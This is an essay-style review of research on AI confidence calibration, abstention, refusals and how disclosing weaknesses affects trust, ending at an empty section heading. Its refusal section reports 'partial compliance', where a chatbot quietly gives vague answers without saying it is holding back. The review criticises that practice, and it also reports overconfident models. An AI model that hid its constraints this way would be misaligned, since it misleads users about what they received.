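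In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) trained a second, simpler model to sort cases by how often the main AI got them right. They asked 272 people to guess whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right in 80% of the cases, and participants learned after each guess whether they had been right.

People working alone got 78.0% right. Those who saw the AI's verdict got 79.0%, and those who also knew that it was right 80% of the time got 79.6%. People who saw its confidence in each verdict got 82.5%, and those who saw its accuracy for similar individuals got 81.5%. Both of these groups did better than either people or the AI alone. Like a standing disclaimer, the single accuracy figure never changed, and it made little difference.

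Participants who saw the AI's confidence scored higher than those who saw where it tends to err, but the differences were not significant. The researchers still conclude that showing where the AI tends to err leads to slightly better trust calibration. The experiment didn't test whether explaining *why* an AI might err helps. Participants saw only a percentage, because the researchers thought the full reasoning would overwhelm them.

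By design, half the AI's errors came with a high confidence score. Both groups were more likely than people who saw only the verdict to follow the AI when an error had a high score, and less likely when it had a low one. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that people may trust a precise number too much even when the scores are well calibrated on average.

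### Is the confidence of current models right?

The benefits of showing a system's confidence depend on how accurate that confidence is, and tests from 2026 show that this varies widely between models and between tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions, and how sure they were of each answer. It graded them with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly reports 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average.

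Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of the newer models. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so the best models lead partly because they were right more often.

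Strong models can still be overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), when OpenAI's model stated a confidence of 90% or more, that confidence averaged about 98%, but the model was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's model was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that, when naming a text's author, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average and was right 5% of the time. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether they were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong.

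Even well-calibrated confidence scores often separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the usual AUC, a measure of this separation, at 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example, a user who wanted to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% by ignoring low-confidence answers would have to discard more than half of the right answers.

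Scores can also be far too high and still be useful for ranking. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling. The model estimated its chance of settling each one and then tried to do so. For the 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open, its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine (10%).

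| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, since a list of problems that a model predicts it will solve will include many that are harder than it predicted. The model also made its estimates before trying the problems, so they may be a poor guide to its confidence in finished answers. But the ranking was informative, with an AUC of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems with estimates of at least 75%, and five of the other 70.

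A mathematician with this table could read "80%" as something closer to 40% and choose problems accordingly. That correction would be wrong for a model that understates its confidence, as the Claude models did when naming authors. Users therefore also need to know how often the model they are using has been right on similar questions when it said "80%".

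## How do users react when a system declines to answer?

A system that can tell which of its answers are weakest can also withhold them. This keeps people from being misled by a wrong answer, but may annoy them. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured that annoyance in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 people in the US 18 questions each, such as what happens if you swallow chewing gum, with replies that seemed to come from a live AI. The AI answered every question for one group and abstained on two or four for the others. When it abstained, some people saw only the sentence "I'm unable to answer that question", while others also saw a reason, either that the AI had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. Half of the answers the AI gave were correct, and half were plausible but made up.

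The table shows people's average satisfaction with each kind of reply, from 1 to 5.

| What the AI did | Correct answers | Invented answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Abstained twice, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Abstained twice, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Abstained four times, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Abstained four times, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

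People liked invented answers much better than no answer, although they rated them less accurate than the correct ones (about 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9). Nahar and colleagues conclude that people value getting a definite answer even when they recognise that it is less accurate. That may be true, but nobody told participants which answers were invented, and a rating of 3.1 suggests that many people half believed them. Someone who believes a false answer has no reason to be dissatisfied with it. A better test would compare abstentions with answers that the same person thought were wrong. The survey question, "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?", also makes a low score likely when there was no answer. When the researchers later asked people whether they would rather get some answer than none, the average response was almost exactly neutral.

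Giving a reason helped when the AI abstained twice, but the gain with four abstentions was small enough to be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show why, but people who saw four abstentions may have read each of the two stock reasons twice and stopped taking them seriously.

Averaged over all 18 replies, satisfaction was 3.38 when the AI always answered and 3.21 when it abstained twice with a reason. These abstentions replaced correct answers as often as invented ones, but a real system would try to withhold only wrong answers. Even if both abstentions had replaced invented answers, the average would be only about 3.26, going by the ratings in the table. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would therefore reward it for guessing.

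Nahar and colleagues found no sign that abstaining from some questions makes an AI's remaining answers more credible. People rated the answers of an AI that sometimes abstained as no more accurate than those of an AI that always answered. The researchers infer that users don't automatically read abstention as a sign of care. In this experiment they would have been wrong to do so, because half of the abstaining AI's answers were still false, and it was no more selective than the other one. The experiment doesn't show whether people would notice, over time, if a system's abstentions did remove errors.

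People disliked single abstentions, but this hardly affected their opinion of the AI as a whole. The five groups did not differ significantly on a questionnaire about its competence, trustworthiness, usefulness and other qualities. The exception was people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who gave the AI that always answered a rating 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale. They were also somewhat worse than others at telling correct answers from invented ones. The users who most like a system that never abstains may therefore be the ones it misleads most easily.

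### Abstention and later advice

Nahar and colleagues measured satisfaction and beliefs about accuracy. A person can dislike an abstention and still accept the system's next piece of advice. Such acceptance is not necessarily appropriate reliance, since the advice may be wrong.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people accepted an AI's advice after it had declined to advise them on earlier decisions. The researchers analysed the choices of 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to take. Each decision had two good options, and the rest were clearly worse. People chose an option, read the AI's message and could then change their minds. For one group, the AI replied "No advice available" twice between the third and sixth decisions. For the other group, it advised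 every time. In the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option that the person had not chosen, and the researchers counted how often people in each group switched to it.

Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance was 38.2% when the AI had always advised and 53.3% when it had sometimes abstained. Among everyone else, acceptance was 73.4% and 68.1% respectively. The five-point drop was not statistically significant, but the self-rated experts and the others did differ significantly in how they reacted to abstention (p = 0.016). Because the others outnumbered the experts three to one, the two changes roughly cancel out over the whole sample. A company that tested abstention on all its users together might conclude that it had no effect.

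The researchers chose at random when the AI would abstain, and all its advice was good. In real use, a system that withholds its weakest advice gives better advice on average, and people might accept more of it for that reason. The experiment rules out this explanation, so it isolates people's reaction to a system that abstains. But participants were reacting to more than the missing advice, because the researchers had told them in the instructions that the AI was designed to advise when its input was likely to be beneficial. A system that withheld advice without explanation might do worse.

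Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often experts accepted advice. When their first choice was a bad one, experts who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. When the AI sometimes abstained, experts accepted the advice they got 61% of the time early on and 67% later. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of weighing each recommendation against one's own view. Experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.14 out of 5 rather than 2.64), while non-experts reported no difference. But the researchers estimate that reduced effort raised the experts' acceptance by 2.3 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point gap unexplained.

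Another possible explanation is that experts lost patience with an AI that kept proposing pointless changes. In cases where the first group got no advice, the AI told the second group to choose the other good option, even if they had already chosen a good one. The researchers found no sign that experts the AI had disagreed with more often accepted less advice later, but with so few experts, this is only weak evidence against the explanation.

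How skilled people thought they were predicted their reaction to abstention, but how well they actually chose before seeing advice did not. Abstention also did not raise the experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations noticeably more than other people's. This fits Nahar and colleagues' finding that abstaining doesn't make the remaining answers more credible.

The evidence on appropriate reliance is weaker. With abstention, the experts' final choices improved relative to other people's (p = 0.036). But the AI never gave bad advice, so accepting more of it could only help, and the experiment couldn't test whether people could reject a wrong recommendation. The GPT-4 tutor experiment had the opposite problem, since most of its advice was bad.

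In the earlier 100-case example, if the AI withholds its answers in the 20 doubtful cases and the user accepts the other 80, the user gets 88 right, the same as when the AI marked those cases. That is eight more than the user gets right by accepting all 100 answers. If the AI withholds 20 answers at random, the total falls from 80 to 76. The gain from well-chosen abstentions shrinks if the user also rejects some of the remaining answers. Each of these rejections, if made at random, loses 0.35 right answers on average, so about 23 would cancel the gain. A drop in acceptance of five percentage points, like the one among the non-experts, would mean about four rejections and lose about 1.5 right answers. On these numbers, well-chosen abstention is worthwhile even if it makes users somewhat less willing to accept the rest of the advice. If a user's own guesses would be even worse than the doubtful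 answers, though, marking those answers is better than withholding them.

### "I don't know" at work

People who use a system for their own work may judge abstention differently from paid study participants. For *Learning from AVA*, Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 users of AVA, an assistant for policy researchers. AVA answers questions using a library of more than 4,000 World Bank reports and links its claims to particular pages. If the reports don't support an answer, it replies "I don't know", gives a brief reason and suggests other ways to ask the question.

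Most of the interviewees welcomed AVA's "I don't know". One called it "half of the answer" because it pointed to a gap in the research. Others took it as a prompt to rephrase the question. Two saw it as just a limitation, and one of them said that if it happened too often, "I'm just going to go and use Google". Another found the phrase rude and wanted the system to ask "do you mean?" instead. How often AVA declined must have mattered too. It declined 40–70% of questions when its library held only about 50 reports, and the rate stayed below 10% after the library grew.

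Many of these users saw abstention as a sign of care, unlike the participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. They had better grounds for this view, since AVA abstained when a check of its draft answer found too little evidence. But they had volunteered to be interviewed, and the interviewer belonged to the team behind the tool, which probably made their comments more favorable.

Some users may also have trusted AVA too much. One said, "It does not fabricate," citing its willingness to admit ignorance, but a system can decline many questions and still get others wrong. In a survey of 118 users, 82% agreed that AVA's insights were accurate and trustworthy. Karnatak and colleagues describe users' trust as calibrated, but they did not compare it with how often the answers were right, so the study does not measure whether users relied on AVA appropriately.

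### Rule-based refusals

A rule-based refusal shows only that a rule exists, so ideally it should not change how much people trust the system's other answers. Researchers have mostly measured how much people dislike being refused, rather than whether refusals change this trust.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways chatbots refuse, reports a 2024 finding by Wester and colleagues that brief denials frustrated people more than replies that gave information or suggested an alternative. People also considered the brief denials less useful and less appropriate. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) says that experiment had about 105 participants. He also describes a much larger study by Pasch (2025), which used about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and pick the better one. Replies normally won 36% of the time, but only 8% of the time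 when the model refused on ethical grounds. These votes don't show whether the refusals were justified, since someone who wanted help with a scam would also vote against a refusal.

Kireyev used public logs of conversations with 15 mostly older models to estimate how a refusal affects whether people send another message. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another, and his estimates rely on this variation. Of the 13 combinations of model and log with enough data, seven showed that a refusal reduced the share of people who carried on by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. A simple comparison of refused and answered requests would often have overstated the effect. For one model, Koala-13b, the estimated drop shrank from 21 points to 3 after adjustment, because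 people who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply.

For one version of GPT-4 Turbo, terse refusals reduced how often people continued the conversation by 17 points, and long ones reduced it by 10. This fits the evidence that people mind a refusal less when it comes with an explanation. But continuing doesn't mean that people were satisfied. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5, 78% of the messages that people wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Leaving isn't necessarily a bad outcome, since the person may have gone to a better source.

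Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared several ways of refusing. They gave 480 people questions to ask a chatbot, each with an imaginary motive. For example, someone asking about the benefits of a balanced diet might be a nutritionist writing teaching material or someone planning a misleading advertisement for a fad diet. Compared with a full answer, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.5 points on a seven-point scale, and a refusal with an explanation lowered it by 2.7. The motive made almost no difference. However, all the questions looked innocent, and people would probably mind less if a chatbot refused an openly dangerous request.

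Participants reacted best to what the researchers call partial compliance, in which the chatbot gives general information, leaves out the specifics and never mentions that it is holding anything back. This lowered satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Zheng and colleagues recommend it to keep users safe and content, but it works at least partly by hiding the constraint. When participants rated how far the chatbot had complied, they put flat refusals 4.2 points below full answers and partial compliance only 1.3 points below, so many probably didn't realise they had been refused. A nutritionist who gets a deliberately vague answer may conclude that the chatbot knows little about diet, or that there is little more to know, whereas after an open refusal she would at least know to look elsewhere.

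## Why can openness about bad news lower trust?

Partial compliance keeps people satisfied by hiding that the chatbot is holding something back. Scientists, doctors and governments are also tempted to withhold information to keep people satisfied, according to the philosopher Byron Hyde in *Lying increases trust in science* (2025). He calls this the transparency paradox because people's trust in an institution depends on its openness, but openness often makes them trust it less.

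Hyde argues that openness raises trust when the news about an institution is good and lowers it when the news is bad, such as a conflict of interest. An institution that wanted only to be trusted would therefore publish good news, hide bad news and invent good news if it had none. In *There Is a Cost to Being Honest About Science*, he calls this a fake solution. Most people think such lies are wrong, and the truth usually comes out.

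He blames the loss of trust on an idealised picture of science, in which scientists are impartial and make no mistakes. People who believe in this "storybook" scientist rightly distrust bad science, but they also distrust imperfect science that deserves trust. He proposes correcting this picture by teaching people how scientists really work. In Bangor University's *Lying increases trust in science, new study finds*, he complains that most people know the world is warming but few know how scientists found out.

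### When is a fall in trust a failure?

A fall in trust is a failure only if the earlier trust was deserved. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time. Anna thinks it is right 95% of the time, and Ben thinks 80%. Both read about its failures and lower their estimates by 13 points, to 82% and 67%. Anna's estimate is now 2 points too high instead of 15, while Ben's, which was correct, is now 13 points too low. A study that measured only average trust would find the same 13-point drop whether its participants were like Anna or like Ben.

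One of Hyde's two main examples comes from the US, where people came to trust doctors less after a 2013 law made doctors' ties to drug companies public. If those ties influence what doctors prescribe, patients who assumed there were no ties had trusted their doctors too much, and at least part of the drop in trust was a correction.

In the other example, hackers broke into the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in 2009 and put thousands of its scientists' emails online. Some readers thought the emails were evidence of a cover-up. Numerous inquiries found no wrongdoing, so in this case the scientists had deserved the trust they lost.

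Bayes' rule shows how genuine emails could mislead people. Suppose a reader puts the odds that a research group is honest at 4 to 1, or 80%, and then reads an email about a "trick" to "hide the decline". If nine in ten groups, honest or dishonest, have written something equally embarrassing, the email is no evidence of dishonesty, and the reader should stay at 80%. But a reader with an idealized view of scientists may think that only one in ten honest groups would write such a thing, compared with nine in ten dishonest ones. That reader would divide the odds by nine, lowering the estimate to about 31%.

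The people who lost trust in equally accurate answers, after Li and colleagues told them that their AI was overconfident, made a similar mistake.

### Should experts hide what people would misunderstand?

The philosopher Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), uses the case of climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be open, honest, sincere or transparent. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, sets out his reasoning and replies to it. Someone who accepts a scientific claim on trust makes two assumptions:

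- People should accept claims that meet scientific standards.
- Scientific institutions work well enough that, when they make a claim, the best explanation is that it meets those standards.

Climate sceptics mostly accept the first assumption but doubt the second. People judge the second by comparing what they see of scientists with a popular idea of how scientists behave. If that idea is wrong, seeing how a sound institution actually works can convince them that the institution is unsound, and they then reject claims they ought to accept.

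John claims that bad news lowers trust that people ought to have, which is a stronger claim than that it lowers trust. He concludes that scientists may "well-lead" the public, the benevolent counterpart of misleading it, by glossing over complications and hiding uncertainty if this brings people to the best-supported beliefs. But he says scientists should not engage in "wishful speaking", which roughly means asserting something because they want people to believe it, whether or not it meets scientific standards.

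Moore objects that well-leading works only if the audience doesn't know about it and already trusts the speaker, so it doesn't help scientists whom people already suspect. It also does extra damage if somebody exposes it. Experts may also misjudge what people can cope with. Moore cites a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer, partly because of an unsubstantiated fear of suicides. An AI developer also makes money from what its customers believe, so it could easily convince itself that hiding a weakness was in everyone's interest.

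The philosopher Onora O'Neill had already partly answered John in her 2002 lectures *A Question of Trust*. She thought the goal should be well-placed trust, meaning trust in people who deserve it and not in people who don't, rather than more trust. To place trust well, people need information they can assess, and large amounts of unsorted material may only confuse them. She also thought deception was a greater threat to trust than secrecy. By her reasoning, the climate emails caused trouble because hardly anyone could interpret thousands of private messages without context, and the answer is to publish things that people can check.

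Moore adds that people rarely assess experts on their own, and instead rely on what he calls trust proxies, such as journalists, campaign groups or politicians who hold an inquiry. During the AIDS crisis, activists learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them, and may have improved the science. System cards could work the same way, since a customer who never reads one can still benefit if a competent critic does.

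Disclosing results rather than methods may also help. Moore cites the economist Andrea Prat's argument that clients who demand an explanation of a fund manager's investment strategy get worse results than clients who just look at the yearly returns, because managers who must explain themselves choose what will seem sensible to the client. For a chatbot, an error rate on a certain kind of question is a result, while the developer's instructions are part of the method. Some of the students who read the GPT-4 tutor's instructions asked for accuracy statistics instead.

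### How much explanation?

An early experiment suggested that explaining too much can lower users' trust in an algorithm. *How Much Information?* (René Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 students on an online course. Other students had graded their essays, and an algorithm had adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the grading less, unless they saw an explanation of how it worked. But if they also saw the raw grades behind the result, their trust fell again. Among students who got the grade they expected, the amount of explanation made no difference.

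Kizilcec measured how much students trusted the grading, not how accurate the grades were. If the raw grades showed that the graders disagreed, students had a reason to trust the grading less, though his result is often taken as a warning against telling users too much.

News readers also seem to want a level of detail that lowers their trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles that had no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Not every disclosure lowered trust, and about two thirds of participants preferred the detailed version. Most of those who preferred a single line still wanted the option to see more detail.

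### Bad news about a vaccine

When a health authority reports a vaccine's side effects, people may think less of the vaccine but more of the authority, because it has shown that it will share bad news. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) measured both effects in experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague reassurance about a hypothetical vaccine, such as that it was "sufficiently effective". Others read specific facts, which in some versions were unfavourable, such as that the vaccine was less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine.

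Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing either, and it lowered their trust and made them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. According to Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, disclosing the drawbacks reduced willingness barely more than vague reassurance did.

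People should be less willing to take a worse vaccine, although a mediocre vaccine may still be much better than none. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen calls the resulting hesitancy "reason-based" and points out that health authorities can still respond with reasons to accept the vaccine. The experiments don't show whether willingness fell by the right amount.

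These results contradict the simple rule that bad news lowers trust, but they don't refute Hyde. His examples involve bad news about the institution itself, whereas the health authorities were describing a vaccine that somebody else had made. An AI developer that publishes its own model's failures is disclosing bad news about its product and its own work at once. Readers might think it more honest and less competent, and the vaccine experiments can't tell us which effect would be larger. (Under some conditions, admitting a weakness even makes people rely on a system more.)

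### Uncertain numbers

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) measured trust in a statistic separately from trust in the people who produced it. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text, for example, put the number of unemployed at 1,484,000. Some people saw only the estimate, some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and some were also told that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows average trust on a seven-point scale.

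| What people saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to trust in the number or its source, while the verbal statement lowered both. Over four experiments with 4,249 people, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in the source by a negligible 0.03. The verbal statement lowered them by 0.55 and 0.21. The researchers also tested a range in a live article about unemployment on the BBC News website and found no significant effect on readers' trust in the figure or the statisticians.

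*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same pattern among 10,519 people in 12 countries. The researchers told participants that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught Covid-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly lowered trust in the figure but not in the people who produced it.

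Van der Bles and colleagues conclude that communicators can state numerical uncertainty with little loss of trust. That is good news for trust in the source. But trust in a number should fall if the number is very imprecise, and the researchers say that some loss of trust in it is reasonable.

The range in the first unemployment text was only about 5% either side of the estimate. In the third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, so the true fall might have been trivial. Including this range lowered trust in the number by just 0.10 points. In the second experiment, which varied the amount of uncertainty, people who saw the most did not trust the number significantly less than people who saw the least. The researchers suggest that without context people couldn't tell whether a range was wide or narrow. If so, trust fell so little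 partly because people didn't know how to interpret the ranges.

The verbal statement seems to have had the opposite problem. It described the same modest uncertainty as the range in the first experiment but lowered trust in the number by a full point. Like a vague warning about AI, it gave people a reason to doubt the number but no indication of how much to doubt it.

In van der Bles and colleagues' fourth experiment, people with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the migration figures less than others did, but learning that the figures were uncertain affected both groups similarly. One might expect politics to make more difference, since Hyde (2026) argues in *Political polarization of trust in science* that ideological bias thrives where people misunderstand how science works.

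### When the bad news comes out later

Most of these experiments measured trust right after the disclosure, before anyone who had hidden bad news could be found out. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, looked at what happens next. They asked 328 people in the UK to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine. In one version, an official confirmed it was 60% effective. In the other, the official said it was between 50% and 70% effective, explained that the data didn't allow more precision, and admitted there might be things scientists didn't know yet.

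Both groups trusted the official equally at first. They then read that the best research put the vaccine's effectiveness nearer to 40%. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell about a third of a standard deviation further among people who had heard the confident version. Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further.

So the official gained nothing by concealing the uncertainty, even at the start. But the cautious official was also wrong, since 40% is outside the range of 50% to 70%. People may have been rewarding a modest tone, which a developer could adopt without improving its forecasts.

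Stedtnitz and colleagues ran a fairer test with 2,165 British adults. They gave people an estimate of a vaccine's safety or effectiveness, with or without a range, and then a worse figure that was just inside the range. The range did not significantly reduce initial confidence in the vaccine, and people who had seen it reacted less badly to the worse figure.

Admitting uncertainty helps only if the uncertainty is real. In 2025 the CDC, the US public health agency, replaced a clear statement that vaccines have no link to autism with text emphasising that a link could not be ruled out. University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read the old text, the new text or neither. People who read the new text thought vaccines riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted the agency less.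 They were wrong to trust vaccines less, because the evidence against a link is strong. The agency may have deserved to lose some trust given what it had published, although that may not be why readers trusted it less.

### People who admit to using AI

The best-known evidence that openness about AI lowers trust is about people disclosing that they use AI, rather than AI systems revealing their limits. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, ran 13 experiments in which participants judged professors, analysts, designers, investment funds and others. In every experiment, participants had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports over 5,000 participants in total. Trust fell by 16% among students whose professor had used AI for grading, by 18% among investors when a firm's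 advertisements disclosed AI use, and by 20% among graphic designers' clients.

Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had checked the result. It also fell, but by less, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop in trust to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that using AI seems to break an accepted norm about how people should do such work. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* divides this into three concerns: whether the behaviour is typical, whether the person is committed and whether the work is authentic.

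These experiments measured trust in a person or firm, so they show little about how people would react if an AI system admitted that it was bad at something. They also measured how much people trusted the person or firm, but not whether that trust was warranted. Nobody compared the professor's grades with and without AI, so the 16% drop could have been too large, too small or about right.

The gap may exist partly because people trust those who say nothing about AI too much. University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) mentions a global survey in which about half of 13,000 people had used AI at work, so silence is weak evidence that somebody did the work unaided. But the penalty also appeared when people already knew that AI was involved. The admission gave them no new information about the work, so it is hard to see their loss of trust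 as a correction of earlier overtrust.

Trust fell even further when a third party revealed the AI use, so the researchers suggest in the University of Arizona article that being upfront may be the better policy. Whether it is better depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose admitting AI use lowers trust by 18% and being exposed would lower it by 30% (the second figure is invented). Staying silent then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 60%.

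The researchers also recommend making AI use seem normal and legitimate at work. Like Hyde's remedy, this would change what people expect, so that an admission no longer shocks them. Trust would become better calibrated if work done with AI is as good as people assume other work to be. If it is worse, people would stop lowering their trust when they had good reason to.

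## When does admitting a weakness make people rely more?

Admitting a weakness usually lowers trust or leaves it about the same, but sometimes it makes people rely on a source more. An admission can excuse errors, make a product more appealing, or leave people with little more than the impression that the source is honest. It can also change how an adviser behaves and how free the person being advised feels to refuse the advice. Most of the evidence comes from advertising and human advisers, so it may not all apply to AI.

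### Explaining why a system makes mistakes

The evidence closest to AI comes from an older kind of automated aid. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students used an automated aid to help them judge whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers explained why it might err. The explanation made students trust and rely on the aid more, even when it didn't deserve this.

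Some of the extra trust may be reasonable. Suppose a student thinks there is an 80% chance that an aid is sound and gets 95% of slides right, and a 20% chance that it is faulty and gets only half right. A faulty aid is ten times as likely to make an error, so one error lowers the chance that the aid is sound from 80% to 29%. If the student learns that shadows can fool even a sound aid, which gets 20% of slides wrong, the error is weaker evidence of a fault and lowers that chance only to 62%.

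But the explanation also means that a sound aid is less accurate than the student thought. A student who takes both facts into account should expect the aid to be right on 68% of slides, compared with 63% without the explanation. A student who accepts the excuse but still thinks a sound aid is right 95% of the time will expect 78%. Either way, the student knows to look harder at the shady slides.

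### A small flaw after the good points

Advertising researchers call a message two-sided if it mentions both benefits and drawbacks. Decades of studies suggest, though with inconsistent results, that such messages make the source seem more credible but can make people less inclined to buy. In *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming*, Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012) found that mentioning a minor drawback can make people more inclined to buy. They call this the blemishing effect.

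The researchers tested this on 141 people reading about hiking boots, 235 students offered a chocolate bar on campus, and 83 people reading about champagne glasses. The flaws were that the boots came in only two colours, the chocolate was slightly broken, and the glasses had no hard box. In each study, some people were less likely to think carefully about the offer. In the boot study, they had to count how often they looked away from the screen, and in the chocolate study, they were about to sit an exam. In the glasses study, they were people whose questionnaire answers showed them to be quick, intuitive thinkers rather than analytical ones.

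| Average response | Less careful, no flaw | Less careful, flaw | More careful, no flaw | More careful, flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots: interest in buying (1–7) | 3.29 | 4.26 | 4.24 | 3.36 |
| Chocolate: bars bought per person | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Glasses: willingness to try (1–5) | 2.74 | 3.83 | 3.94 | 2.83 |

The flaw attracted people who were thinking less carefully and put off those thinking more carefully. Ein-Gar and colleagues suggest that a minor flaw makes inattentive people go back over the good points they just heard, which then seem even better. The table fits this explanation, because in each case the flaw raised less careful people's interest to about the level of careful people who heard of no flaw, as if it had only made them notice the product's good points. If so, the effect doesn't depend on the seller seeming honest.

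In a fourth study, 136 people read about boots and saw a picture of them beside a damaged box. On a scale from −3 to 3, distracted people rated the boots 2.17 if they saw the box after reading about the good points and 1.45 if they saw it first. The order made no difference to people who were not distracted. Nobody saw an undamaged box, so the study doesn't show whether the damage itself helped.

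All these flaws were trivial. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business's summary of the research, the effect fails if the negative information is very strong.

### A warning remembered weeks later

A serious warning may also make a product more appealing, but only after a delay. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013) showed 71 smokers in Israel an advertisement for a new cigarette brand, with or without a health warning, and offered to sell them packs. When delivery was within a day, smokers who saw the warning ordered 0.75 packs on average, compared with 3.00 for the others. When delivery was three months away, those who saw the warning ordered 5.16 packs, compared with 0.87 for the others.

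A similar reversal happened when people had to remember the advertisement. Women who had just seen one for an artificial sweetener ordered an average of 0.33 packages if it included a warning and 5.50 if it didn't. Women who got the offer two weeks later ordered 2.92 if the advertisement had included the warning and 0.80 if it hadn't. In another study, men rated an advertisement for a hair-loss drug about equally trustworthy with or without a warning right after seeing it. Two weeks later, they rated the version with the warning 4.88 out of 7 and the version without it 3.35.

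Steinhart and colleagues argue that distance in time makes people think more about the gist of a message and less about details such as side effects, leaving the impression that the advertiser told both sides. In a follow-up on the sweetener advertisement, general statements such as "I saw a warning" made up 21% of what people recalled soon afterwards and 63% of what a different group recalled days later.

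Psychologists already knew that a reason to doubt a message can influence people less over time. In a meta-analysis of this "sleeper effect", Kumkale and Albarracín found that people became more persuaded over time if both the message and the reason to doubt it had made a strong impression at first. The increase was larger when the reason came after the message. The sleeper effect only means that the warning's influence fades. Steinhart and colleagues make the stronger claim that people who saw a warning about something end up keener on it than people who never saw the warning.

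The evidence for that claim is fragile. Each group had only about 20 people, several comparisons barely reached statistical significance, and orders varied so widely that a few large ones could have produced the averages of 5.16 and 5.50.

### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

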